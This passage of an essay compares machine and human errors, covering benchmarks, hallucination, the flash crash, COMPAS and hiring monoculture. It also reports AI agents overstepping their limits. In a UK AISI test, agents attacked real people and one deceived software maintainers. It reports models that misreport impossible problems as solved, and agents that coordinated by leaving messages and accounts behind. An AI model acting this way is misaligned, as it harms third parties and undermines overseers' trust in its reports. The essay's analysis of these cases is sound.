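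The team then tested 18 models. The five best answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and given several tries they could solve every family. But they averaged only 85.8% when they had to get all four questions in a family right on all four attempts. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on complete families.

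If a model with 97.8% accuracy erred at random, its chance of answering sixteen questions in a row correctly would be 0.978^16, or about 70%. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 92.4%, so its errors must cluster in a small number of families of questions that it repeatedly gets wrong. An employer who tested the right questions would have a decent chance of finding these errors.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, breaks this down further: 31% involved a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% involved counting objects. Giving a model more time to reason helped much less with images than with text, presumably because reasoning cannot recover an object that the model has failed to pick out.

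The benchmark is weak evidence of how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had got wrong. It also doesn't prove that people are more reliable. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, but the raters averaged only 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models' scores on the full set. People get bored and lose count, and without a score for people who answer all sixteen versions, we cannot say whether they would do better than the models. The case for calling these errors non-human is based on their content and on their appearance in systems that can prove difficult theorems.

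Other tests also show that a single run can mislead. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026), the first-run scores of two OpenAI models were statistically hard to tell apart. Over repeated runs, GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems in one group every time, while GPT-6 Sol solved only 16 of them every time. *EarthRecord* (2026), which tests models on changes in land seen from satellites, asked each model 226 questions three times. The six leading models gave both right and wrong answers to 11 to 28 of them. But four of the six got more questions wrong all three times than they answered inconsistently, so comparing their repeated answers would have missed most of the questions they got wrong.

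Models can also be steadier than people. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares answers to questions about values across different wordings. People gave the same answer about 85% of the time, one model about 90%, and the other eight models 100%. Reversing the order of the options in a survey question about politics moved people's answers by 4.4 percentage points, three models' answers by half a point or less, and a fourth model's by 10.6 points. Inconsistency is therefore common in people too, but the pattern in models can be strange, because a model may answer consistently about capital punishment and inconsistently about coffee mugs.

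Inconsistency matters more when a model acts as an agent. If it gets each step right 97% of the time, independently of the others, and nobody corrects its mistakes, it will fail more than half of all tasks with 23 steps. This calculation is pessimistic because agents catch some of their own mistakes.

### False answers without question marks

Watson's five question marks warned the audience that its answer might be wrong, but language models often give false answers without warning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that none of three popular models gave the right title or year when asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation.

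The paper traces such answers to how developers train and test models. A model first learns to predict text. It learns to spell correctly because spelling follows patterns. But nobody can work out a dissertation title from a pattern, so the model produces a likely one based on what such titles look like. The paper proves that this stage would generate errors even if the training text contained none. Roughly, producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones, and when a fact is arbitrary and rare in the training text, valid and invalid statements about it look alike.

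Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the chance of being right is p, a guess earns p points on average, so even guessing somebody's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer instead loses c points, a guess earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of three points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. *Jeopardy!* has such a penalty, since a player who buzzes in and gets a clue wrong loses its value. That is one reason Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, list accurate confidence estimates among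 the game's demands.

Students guess for the same reason in exams that don't penalize wrong answers. They mostly stop after the exam, because guessing at work has consequences. A librarian who invented titles, for example, would soon lose her job. The incentive to guess is therefore familiar, but learned systems keep guessing in situations where a competent person would say she didn't know.

*Innovation* (2026) points out a limit of an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which has no notion of truth apart from the training documents. Under that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even a true one, so its results are about novelty as much as falsehood.

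In 2026, models also make confident false claims about their own work. The engineering study tested models on pairs of problems, one solvable and one impossible, and found that a model can correctly identify a problem as impossible in its working and still report it as solved. Guessing doesn't explain this very well, because the model had already produced the correct answer.

### A norm that the model could state

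A more serious mismatch emerged in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well AI agents could hack into a simulated network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project and deceived its maintainers. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

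AISI's set-up contributed, because some instructions wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution and none forbade deceiving people. It was also unclear whether the agent had been treating its targets as real, so AISI replayed the situation from a summary of earlier events. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, researchers either let the model continue or asked it whether continuing would be harmful. The model often answered that it would be, but when left to continue, it attacked. It did so no less often when the summary stated that the target was a real person unconnected with the test.

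The cause is uncertain, but one plausible explanation is that a model's judgment of an action and the action itself are separate outputs. Developers reward a model for sound answers about right and wrong and for finishing difficult tasks, but this does not guarantee that its moral judgments will govern its actions. The two need not conflict, however. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

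People also break rules they can state. Someone who judges that he should stop drinking and then orders another glass shows what philosophers call weakness of will. He still holds that judgment while he drinks, whereas in AISI's replays the model's admission of harm and its attack seem to have come from separate runs. In the runs that attacked, the model's written reasoning often included the false conclusion that the target was simulated, but never the false conclusion that a simulated target was real. AISI calls this "motivated reasoning", which is closer to self-deception than to weakness of will.

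People deceive themselves too. An employee who cheats customers to meet a sales target may tell himself that nobody really loses. He can believe this only if he doesn't look too closely, and proof that a customer had lost her savings would stop at least some people like him. But telling Mythos 5 that its target was real did not change how often it attacked. Nor has anyone identified a temptation in the model that corresponds to the drink. The comparison describes the behaviour fairly well but explains very little of it. For deployers, this means that asking a model about a rule is a poor test of whether it will follow the rule.

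### The flash crash

The flash crash of 6 May 2010, Tufekci's other example, came from the way several programs interacted. American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. In a joint report, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, two American regulators, traced the sequence to a mutual-fund company trying to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

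That rule makes sense only if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then began trading them with one another. Volume rose, so the program sold faster. If trading rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 20,000 because the same contracts are changing hands twice, the program goes from selling 900 a minute to 1,800, even though there are no new buyers. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more than before. Some shares briefly traded at a penny and others at $100,000.

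The regulators' account is disputed. American prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, who had been placing large orders he intended to cancel, and he pleaded guilty in 2016. On either account, the programs need not have learned anything. The selling rule was short and simple, and it worked as written.

A broker told to sell the same contracts would probably have stopped to ask why the price was falling, although people panic in markets too. The regulators found some evidence for this in an earlier sale of the same size by the same company. That sale, in which traders took account of price and time, lasted more than five hours, while the program finished in about twenty minutes.

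Learned systems can also interact in unplanned ways. During AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge. Later agents found the messages and used accounts the first agent had left behind.

### What greater capability has changed

Errors like "Toronto" have become much rarer as models have got better at identifying what a question requires. They still occur, since Kelly and colleagues could fill 13 families with strict instructions about what an answer must contain or avoid. If Mollick's impression is right, the best models also invent facts less often, but tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance still reward guessing.

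Instability has fallen too, but unevenly. The weakest model in *Humanity's First Exam* passed 18.6% of the families, while GPT-6.2 Astra passed 92.4%. But Claude Fable 5.2, which is level with Astra near the top of Epoch's capabilities index, passed only 73.7%. An employer therefore can't infer how stable a model will be from its general ability, particularly with images.

Shortcuts are likely to persist as models improve, because the fault is in the records. A more capable training method would find the agency's résumé template sooner than a crude one. Better general knowledge might help a language model ignore the template, but only if the developer doesn't then train the model to reproduce the carrier's past results. Adversarial inputs persist because the people looking for them can also use better models.

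The gap between stating a norm and following it does not reliably shrink as models become more capable. The Indian Express reported that Mythos 5 showed motivated reasoning more often than less capable models from the same company, so capability may have widened it. The other three models in Anthropic's replays had low attack rates, which suggests that training can narrow the gap, although it is unclear from these rates which part of the training did so.

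More capable programs might not have prevented the flash crash, because each trader had good reason to sell quickly while everyone else was selling. An automatic five-second pause in trading stopped the fall in the futures market. American regulators later introduced similar pauses for individual shares, which work however capable the programs are.

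## How far machine errors overlap with human errors and with each other

Errors like "Toronto" are memorable, so they are poor evidence of how a system usually goes wrong. To find out whether machines and people generally err differently, researchers have to give both the same cases and compare their mistakes. They have done this with pictures, everyday reasoning, puzzles and school mathematics, and the results depend a good deal on the task.

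### Measuring whether two deciders make the same mistakes

Suppose we know the right decision for each of 100 job applicants, and a recruiter and a screening system each get 80 right. They may have made the same 20 mistakes or 20 different ones. Counting how often they agree won't tell us much, because two deciders who are usually right will usually agree. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) addresses this with a measure called error consistency, which corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

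Let p be the first decider's accuracy and q the second's. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right in a share pq of the cases and both wrong in a share (1 − p)(1 − q). The agreement to expect by chance is therefore

c = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q),

and error consistency, written κ (kappa), is

κ = (observed agreement − c) / (1 − c).

For the recruiter and the screener, c is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If they share 10 of their 20 mistakes, both are right about 70 applicants and both are wrong about 10. Observed agreement is 0.80, and κ is 0.12/0.32, or 0.375. If they share only 4 mistakes, which is the overlap expected by chance, agreement is 0.68 and κ is 0. κ would be 1 if they shared all 20 mistakes and −0.25 if they shared none.

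κ ignores what the wrong answers were. If a contestant had written "Milwaukee" where Watson wrote "Toronto", κ would count the two as agreeing, since both were wrong. κ is also hard to interpret when one decider is nearly perfect. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a model's κ with people must approach 0 as its accuracy approaches 100%. If the screener gets 98 applicants right and two wrong, κ is only 0.15 even when the recruiter misjudged the same two. A low κ can therefore mean either that a machine errs on different cases than people do or that it makes very few errors.

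### People and networks looking at pictures

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen image networks, all trained on the same large set of labelled photographs. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of sixteen categories, such as car, dog or chair. Some pictures were line drawings or silhouettes, and others showed one object with the texture of another.

On the pictures with the wrong texture, pairs of people had an average κ of 0.331. ResNet-50, a standard network, had a κ of 0.068 with people. CORnet-S, whose builders modelled it on the primate visual system, did no better, at 0.066, and a network from 2012 scored 0.080. But the networks agreed strongly with each other. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.711, and two networks of quite different design reached 0.793 on line drawings. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and networks were probably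 using very different strategies. They were careful about inferring similar strategies from similar errors, because two deciders can make the same mistakes for different reasons.

Those networks are now old, and *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with more kinds of network, including vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. Earlier studies had often pooled mild and severe versions of the same distortion, such as blurring or added noise. Xu and colleagues instead grouped the distorted pictures by how much each distortion lowered people's accuracy. They excluded pictures so damaged that people were guessing, because people who are guessing don't share an error pattern that a machine could match.

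People agreed with each other about which pictures were hard much more closely than any model matched them. Vision-language models were the most consistently close to people across mild and severe distortions. When the distortion was mild, older convolutional networks resembled people more than newer vision transformers did, although the transformers were often more accurate. The transformers resembled people more when the distortion was severe.

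The gap narrowed when Xu and colleagues compared the wrong answers themselves. When pictures were mildly distorted, several models gave the same wrong label as a person almost as often as two people gave the same wrong label. Xu and colleagues think some distorted pictures contain misleading features that lead people and machines to the same mistake. For example, a blurred cat might look like a small dog to both.

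There is good evidence that machines err differently from people on images, but most of it comes from networks that are no longer the best. The vision-language models in the 2026 study were CLIP and BLIP, which are much simpler than the models people now talk to. *LAION-C* (2025) found that the best vision models now match or outperform people even on distorted images, so a low κ will increasingly reflect the models' accuracy. Some difference probably remains, as *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) found signs that newer models still sometimes rely on different parts of an image than people do when describing a scene.

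### Are language models' mistakes scattered?

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier on Security, January 2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that language models make mistakes people are not used to. They write that human mistakes occur at the edges of a person's knowledge and tend to come with an admission of ignorance. Human mistakes also cluster, so someone who gets one calculus question wrong will probably get others wrong. A language model's mistakes, they argue, come with no sign of doubt and are spread across all topics, so a model may be as likely to suggest that cabbages eat goats as to get a calculus question wrong.

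This matters because institutions have built their checks around human mistakes. Casinos rotate their dealers because people get careless when they repeat a task for too long, and hospital staff count the instruments after an operation. The parcel carrier's second interviewer is a similar check. Schneier and Sanders suggest either building models whose mistakes are more human or inventing checks that suit the mistakes models make. One such check is to ask a model the same question many times in different words, which a person would not tolerate.

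People, like models, are sensitive to wording and fall for some of the same tricks. But models have also been tricked into answering dangerous questions spelled out in pictures made of keyboard symbols, which would not fool a person.

The claim that mistakes are scattered has not held up well. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the best model's errors were concentrated in a few families of questions. Three studies from 2026 compare the mistakes of people and language models more directly.

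### Stew on the table

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short stories about everyday events, with a choice of two endings. In one story, the coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, and the choice is whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. It gets colder, since it isn't on the stove, and 79% of people said so. When the researchers replaced the coffee with stew, fewer than 1% said it gets colder.

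People were right 71% of the time. Gemma-4-12b, the model whose answers best matched theirs, was right 61% of the time and did worse on the same kinds of story. Both people and models, for instance, made more mistakes with compass directions when a story was about a painting than when it was about a city, although the reasoning was the same. Across the 22 combinations of topic and question format, Gemma-4-12b's results had a correlation of 0.89 with people's, where 1 would be a perfect match. The match was only moderate for individual stories.

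In a second group of 70 people, those who got a question wrong the first time were nearly four times as likely to get it wrong again later, so these errors were not just lapses of attention. People also defended their wrong answers when asked about them, so they don't reliably doubt their mistakes either.

Some of the shared mistakes may be reasonable readings of odd stories. For example, someone who turns on a stove while there is stew on the table is probably about to heat the stew. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that the stories are somewhat ambiguous, which is why they asked only which ending was more likely. If the "wrong" answers were sensible, the overlap shows a similarity in how models and people read stories, not in how they fail.

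The most capable models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 was right 87% of the time, mostly because they avoided mistakes that people made. Studdiford and Lupyan's evidence of overlap is therefore strongest for models that employers would be unlikely to choose today.

### Puzzles and the rules people invent

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes on grid puzzles in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the odd shape out red and the others blue. The most common mistake was to colour the rightmost shape red, which works in the first two examples but not in the third.

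To find such rules automatically, the researchers started with a short computer program that solves a puzzle correctly. They had a language model change a few lines at a time, and kept any version that produced exactly the same wrong grid that a person or machine had given. The altered program is a guess at the rule the solver followed, but it doesn't show how the solver arrived at that rule.

On one set of puzzles, the programs altered to reproduce people's mistakes were about 19% shorter than the correct programs. When the same procedure reproduced correct answers, the programs were 5% shorter. Machines' mistakes also came from oversimplified rules, and less accurate machines simplified more. The most common mistake for both people and machines was relying on the wrong feature, such as which shape was rightmost.

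LeGris and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell human mistakes from machine mistakes by the operations in the programs. Each classifier's score was how often it ranked a randomly chosen machine mistake as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human mistake on the same puzzle, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The classifiers scored 0.65 to 0.69, so the two kinds of mistake differed, but not by much. For the two machine set-ups that were more accurate than people, the scores were 0.57 to 0.63, which was not reliably better than guessing.

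This result probably makes the mistakes look more alike than they are. The method could reproduce only about half of the wrong answers, and it searched close to the correct rule, so it would be most likely to miss bizarre answers. The classifiers were also given only rough counts of operations, so one with more detailed input might tell the mistakes apart more accurately.

People and machines also failed on different puzzles. People's success rates correlated with a machine's at only 0.30 to 0.34, while the four machine set-ups correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. Some of that higher correlation must be because three of the four were the same model with different amounts of time to reason. As with the mildly distorted pictures, people and machines were more alike in which wrong answers they gave than in which puzzles they got wrong. In *ARCANA*, Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) built similar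 puzzles around real-world objects and events, such as rings threaded on a column, and found that people could solve them reliably while the models they tested did worse.

So a manager at the carrier who reads a model's mistakes may well understand them, since many come from a rule that is too simple. But she can't assume that the model will get the applications she finds easy right and need help only with the hard ones.

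### Machine mistakes that are more alike than people's

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, found the opposite of the difference Schneier and Sanders described. They collected 224 answers that high-school pupils had written to 14 exam problems, and had language models of varying ability write another 224 while playing the part of pupils. They converted each mistake into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how tightly the mistakes grouped together. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups, the machines' mistakes scored 0.518 and the pupils' 0.334. The best-fitting statistical model sorted the machines' mistakes into 27 groups of closely similar mistakes and the pupils' into 6 looser groups.

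This is a small study, and the numbers also reflect wording, which tends to be more uniform in machine writing. Models imitating weak pupils may also make stereotyped mistakes. Schneier and Sanders wrote about which topics a model gets wrong, whereas Mao and colleagues looked at how it goes wrong within a topic, so a model could repeat familiar kinds of mistake on unpredictable topics.

The study also found that language models graded the machines' answers more accurately than the pupils'. Gemini 3 Pro was at least two points off the expert's mark for 28.7% of the pupils' answers and 12.8% of the machines'. When a second person re-marked 50 of the pupils' answers, none of the marks differed by that much. Rewriting the pupils' work in a tidier style barely improved the grading. Pupils graded by a machine may lose marks because of whatever makes their mistakes different from a machine's.

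None of the three studies tested the part of Schneier and Sanders's argument about whether a model signals doubt when it is wrong. There is some reason to believe that part, because developers score models in a way that rewards guessing.

### COMPAS and the two kinds of fairness

Unlike the mistakes in these studies, a mistake by COMPAS could contribute to someone losing their freedom. COMPAS, the commercial risk score that ProPublica's journalists checked, uses a questionnaire and a defendant's record to predict whether they will reoffend. American courts have used it in bail and sentencing decisions, including in Wisconsin, where a defendant challenged its role in his sentence.

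Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, compared the COMPAS scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years, counting an arrest for a new offence as reoffending. Of the Black defendants whom COMPAS had marked as higher risk, 63% reoffended, compared with 59% of the white defendants. But among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had marked 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had marked 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

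Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the score was informative and unbiased because it classified Black and white defendants correctly at about the same rate. ProPublica answered that this reflected the perspective of the judges who used the score, and that a defendant who had been wrongly labelled would see it very differently.

Both sides had their figures right. Scaled to 100 defendants in each group and rounded, they look like this:

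| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 37 | 21 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 22 | 14 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 14 | 19 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 27 | 46 |

Northpointe's test uses the top two rows. Of the defendants labeled higher-risk, 37 of 59 Black defendants and 21 of 35 white defendants reoffended, so the label means about the same for both groups. ProPublica's test uses the second and fourth rows. Of the defendants who did not reoffend, 22 of 49 Black defendants were labeled higher-risk, but only 14 of 60 white defendants were.

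The two tests conflict because the groups had different rates of rearrest, 51% and 40% in the table. Let b be the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of higher-risk labels that prove correct, and m the share of reoffenders that the score misses. The share of non-reoffenders who get a higher-risk label is then

b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

Suppose a "high risk" label is right equally often for two groups and misses the same share of reoffenders in each. If the groups reoffend at different rates, the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled high risk must also differ. In 2016 Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, proved that no score can be equally reliable for both groups and also have equal error rates unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. A court could even out the false alarms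 by using a different cutoff for each group, but then the label would mean different things for Black and white defendants.

The rates are open to question. Arrests depend partly on where the police patrol, so a group can have a higher rate of rearrest without committing more crimes. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also found that a mistake in how ProPublica built its data had inflated the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake made little difference to the disputed false alarms and misses.

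COMPAS's errors were fairly similar to human errors. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid paid people online, with no training in criminal justice, to predict whether 1,000 of the Broward County defendants would reoffend. Each person read a short description of a defendant's age, sex and criminal record that did not mention race. Pooled by majority vote, their predictions were right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. People also gave more false alarms for Black defendants than for white ones (37% against 27%). COMPAS and the pooled predictions agreed on about 69% of defendants, which gives a κ of about 0.31, close to the figure for pairs of people looking at odd pictures.

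The comparison slightly favored people, because Dressel and Farid told them after each case whether they had been right. In 2020 Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues found that without that feedback, people did worse than algorithms. But the mathematical conflict between the two kinds of fairness doesn't depend on who is predicting. A judge as accurate as COMPAS would also have to choose between them, probably without knowing it, because nobody tabulates a judge's predictions. The strongest complaint about COMPAS therefore has little to do with non-human errors.

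### Mistakes that models share

A defendant who gets a harsh judge can appeal, and an applicant whom one recruiter misjudges can apply elsewhere, but this helps only if the next decision-maker does not repeat the first one's mistake.

Models from different companies often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. On another set of questions, answered by 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice.

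Errors overlapped more among models from the same company, and also among more accurate models, even when those came from different companies and had different designs. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but they share a larger proportion of the mistakes that remain.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found something similar in forecasting. On 568 yes-or-no questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated with one another at 0.74 to 0.82. Some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data, which would have distorted these figures. The paper lists overlapping training data and similar methods of training on human feedback among the possible causes of the correlations.

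Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any claim that models agree "too much" rests on an assumption about how much independent models would agree, and on which models and questions the researcher picks. Some questions are hard for everyone and some wrong answers are nearly right, so two good students who had never met would also make some of the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues concede that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Even so, an employer who uses a second model to check the first shouldn't count on it to catch most of the mistakes.

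Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. They had 20 models score 60 real résumés, and assumed that each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, an applicant would have a 0.75^20, or about 0.3%, chance of getting no interviews. When each firm used a model picked at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. Some of them may have been poor candidates, so this figure doesn't measure how many were wronged.

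### Rejected everywhere for one reason

Real hiring data show the same pattern on a smaller scale. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the records of pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played a set of online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the employer's current staff from other players, then used it to decide which applicants to recommend. An applicant's results stayed on file for 330 days, so one poor performance could affect her applications to several employers.

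The models turned down 41.8% of applications on average. If those decisions had been independent, about 3% of people who applied for four jobs would have received no recommendations, but 10% did. Among people who applied for ten jobs, the figure was 4%, also well above chance. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies that did not all rely on one vendor. The number of applicants who received no replies in that experiment was about what independent decisions would produce.

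The researchers ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of the models, and each applicant would have got a recommendation from at least 52. But people apply for jobs near home and in their own line of work. On more realistic assumptions, an applicant would have to apply for 25 jobs to be almost certain of one recommendation, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. The study shows that rejections were shared, but not how many were mistakes, because it did not test whether the games predict good work. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) acknowledges that some people deserve to be turned down everywhere, such as would-be lawyers who haven't passed the bar exam.

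Leila doesn't deserve to be marked down for writing her dates in words. If only the parcel carrier does this, she loses one job and may get the next, but if every customer-service centre in her town buys the same screener, she loses all of those jobs. Creel and Hellman (2021) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that this difference matters morally. In their view, a single arbitrary decision normally doesn't wrong the person it misjudges. Arbitrariness matters morally when it excludes a person from many opportunities at once, which can happen when many decision-makers use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data.

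One may doubt the first half of this. If Leila is entitled to a decision on relevant grounds, the carrier wronged her even if she found a better job the next day. The second half doesn't depend on the first. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of the same 1,000 good applicants. Together they make 1,000 wrongful rejections, however those are distributed. If their mistakes are unrelated, a typical applicant suffers one, and practically nobody suffers ten. If they all use the same screener, 100 people suffer all ten and the other 900 suffer none. Each employer is as accurate as before and treats applicants no worse, but 100 people can't find work.

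Shared models can also benefit applicants. Employers who turn down the same people compete for those who remain, so successful applicants have more offers to choose from, and the number of jobs stays the same. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, applicants who found work ended up, on average, at employers they liked better when all the firms used one model, but that average leaves out applicants who found no job. Applying widely also brought less of an advantage, which helps people who have little time for it, such as Leila when she was caring for her father. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises related theoretical work as finding that shared algorithms can help applicants find suitable jobs while making outcomes more variable for those at high risk. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much a gain for many people can make up for the complete exclusion of a few.

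Employers did this to people long before they had computers, through blacklists and shared prejudice. Victims of prejudice usually know what they have in common and can organise or go to court, but people who write their dates in words don't know they are a group. An audit of the carrier alone would not reveal the problem either, because it depends on what the other employers do. Bommasani and colleagues could see it only because one vendor held the records of all 156.

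## What blame and excuse assume, and how people apply them to machines

If ten employers reject Leila because she writes her dates in words, something has gone badly wrong, but nobody is necessarily at fault. When a person makes an error, we often infer a fault without noticing that we're doing it. If a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug because she misread a label in large, clear print, most of us conclude that she wasn't paying attention. We infer this from the error, because we know that almost anyone who looks properly at such a label reads it correctly.

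An error is stronger evidence of carelessness when the task is easier. Suppose nurses are careless 5% of the time. They misread a clear label once in 100 readings when careless and once in 10,000 when attentive, so carelessness accounts for about 84% of the misreadings. If the label is so faded that attentive nurses misread it once in 200 readings, and careless ones still do so once in 100, carelessness accounts for only about 10% of the misreadings. An error that a competent person would almost never make is thus good evidence that the person who made it was at fault. Non-human errors are, by definition, errors of this kind, so when a machine makes one, it is tempting to infer that the machine was careless or stupid.

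### What an excuse does

The philosopher J. L. Austin studied fault by examining how people try to escape blame. His *A Plea for Excuses* (1956) separates justifications from excuses. Someone who justifies an action accepts responsibility for it but denies that it was bad, while someone who excuses it admits that it was bad but denies full responsibility. For example, a man who drops a tea tray because of a wasp has an excuse, but if he drops it to prevent a family quarrel, he has a justification.

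Different excuses point to failures at different stages of acting. Austin's stages include gathering information, appreciating the situation, planning, deciding and carrying out the decision. Clumsiness is a failure in carrying something out, while thoughtlessness is more often a failure to appreciate the situation. To show how fine the distinctions are, he imagines your donkey and mine in the same field. I shoot yours by mistake if I took it for mine, but by accident if I aim at mine and yours steps into the way.

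Austin quotes an 1874 case in which a man's freedom depended on such distinctions. An asylum attendant called Finney was bathing a patient, Thomas Watkins, and asked him to get out so that he could run a clean bath. A new attendant distracted Finney with a question, and Finney turned on the hot water by mistake and scalded Watkins to death. The judge told the jury that if Finney had known Watkins was still in the bath, turning the wrong tap would have been gross negligence, because he ought to have looked. But Finney said he thought Watkins had got out, and the jury acquitted him. Whether the same act counted as a crime or an accident depended on what Finney believed.

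If a learned system had been running the bath, engineers could still look for the stage that failed, such as a sensor that reported an empty bath or a valve that stuck. Finney's excuse identified what went wrong, but it also showed that he had not been indifferent to whether Watkins got burnt.

### Resentment, and who is exempt from it

Strawson (1962), in *Freedom and Resentment*, explains why the attitude behind an injury matters so much to the injured person. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will resent the contempt in a way that I won't resent the accident. In Strawson's view, people demand some degree of goodwill from one another, and resentment is a reaction to its absence. Moral indignation is the same reaction on behalf of somebody else, and guilt is its counterpart in the person who did the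 harm.

Strawson divides the pleas that soften resentment into two groups. Those in the first, such as "he didn't know" and "he was pushed", show that the injury was compatible with goodwill, though we might still rightly resent the person on another occasion. Those in the second, such as "he's only a child", suggest that resentment towards him is out of place more generally. The philosopher Paul Russell calls pleas of this second kind exemptions. Towards someone who is exempt, we tend to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude and think about how to manage, treat or train him. We can't really quarrel with him, because quarrelling with someone means assuming that he could take our side seriously.

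Most people would take the objective attitude towards the parcel carrier's screener. Leila may want the carrier to repair it or switch it off, but she would gain nothing by reproaching it. If that is right, the screener is exempt from blame rather than excused. Calling its error an honest mistake would be misleading, because it could not have made a dishonest one. This assumes the screener is not a moral agent. Few people would dispute that for a program that adds up weights, though some philosophers are less sure about more capable systems. The carrier has no such exemption. If it has never checked whom its screener turns away, Leila may resent its indifference to people like her.

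### When someone should have thought

Strawson's account fits blame for contempt better than blame for forgetfulness. Finney bore Watkins no ill will, and people who cause harm through negligence often don't realize they are doing anything risky. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked how blame could be fair in such cases. Greenberg's *But What Does that Say About Me?* quotes Hart's example of an exchange over a broken vase, in which one person pleads that he just didn't think and the other replies that he should have.

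Hart argued that we may punish people who had the normal physical and mental capacities to do what the law requires and a fair opportunity to use them. These include the capacities to think before acting and to tell a dangerous situation from a harmless one. We say that someone couldn't have helped it only when we have particular evidence, for instance that his memory was defective or that repeated instructions had made no difference. Hart therefore wanted courts to ask both whether a reasonable person would have taken the precaution and whether the accused could have taken it.

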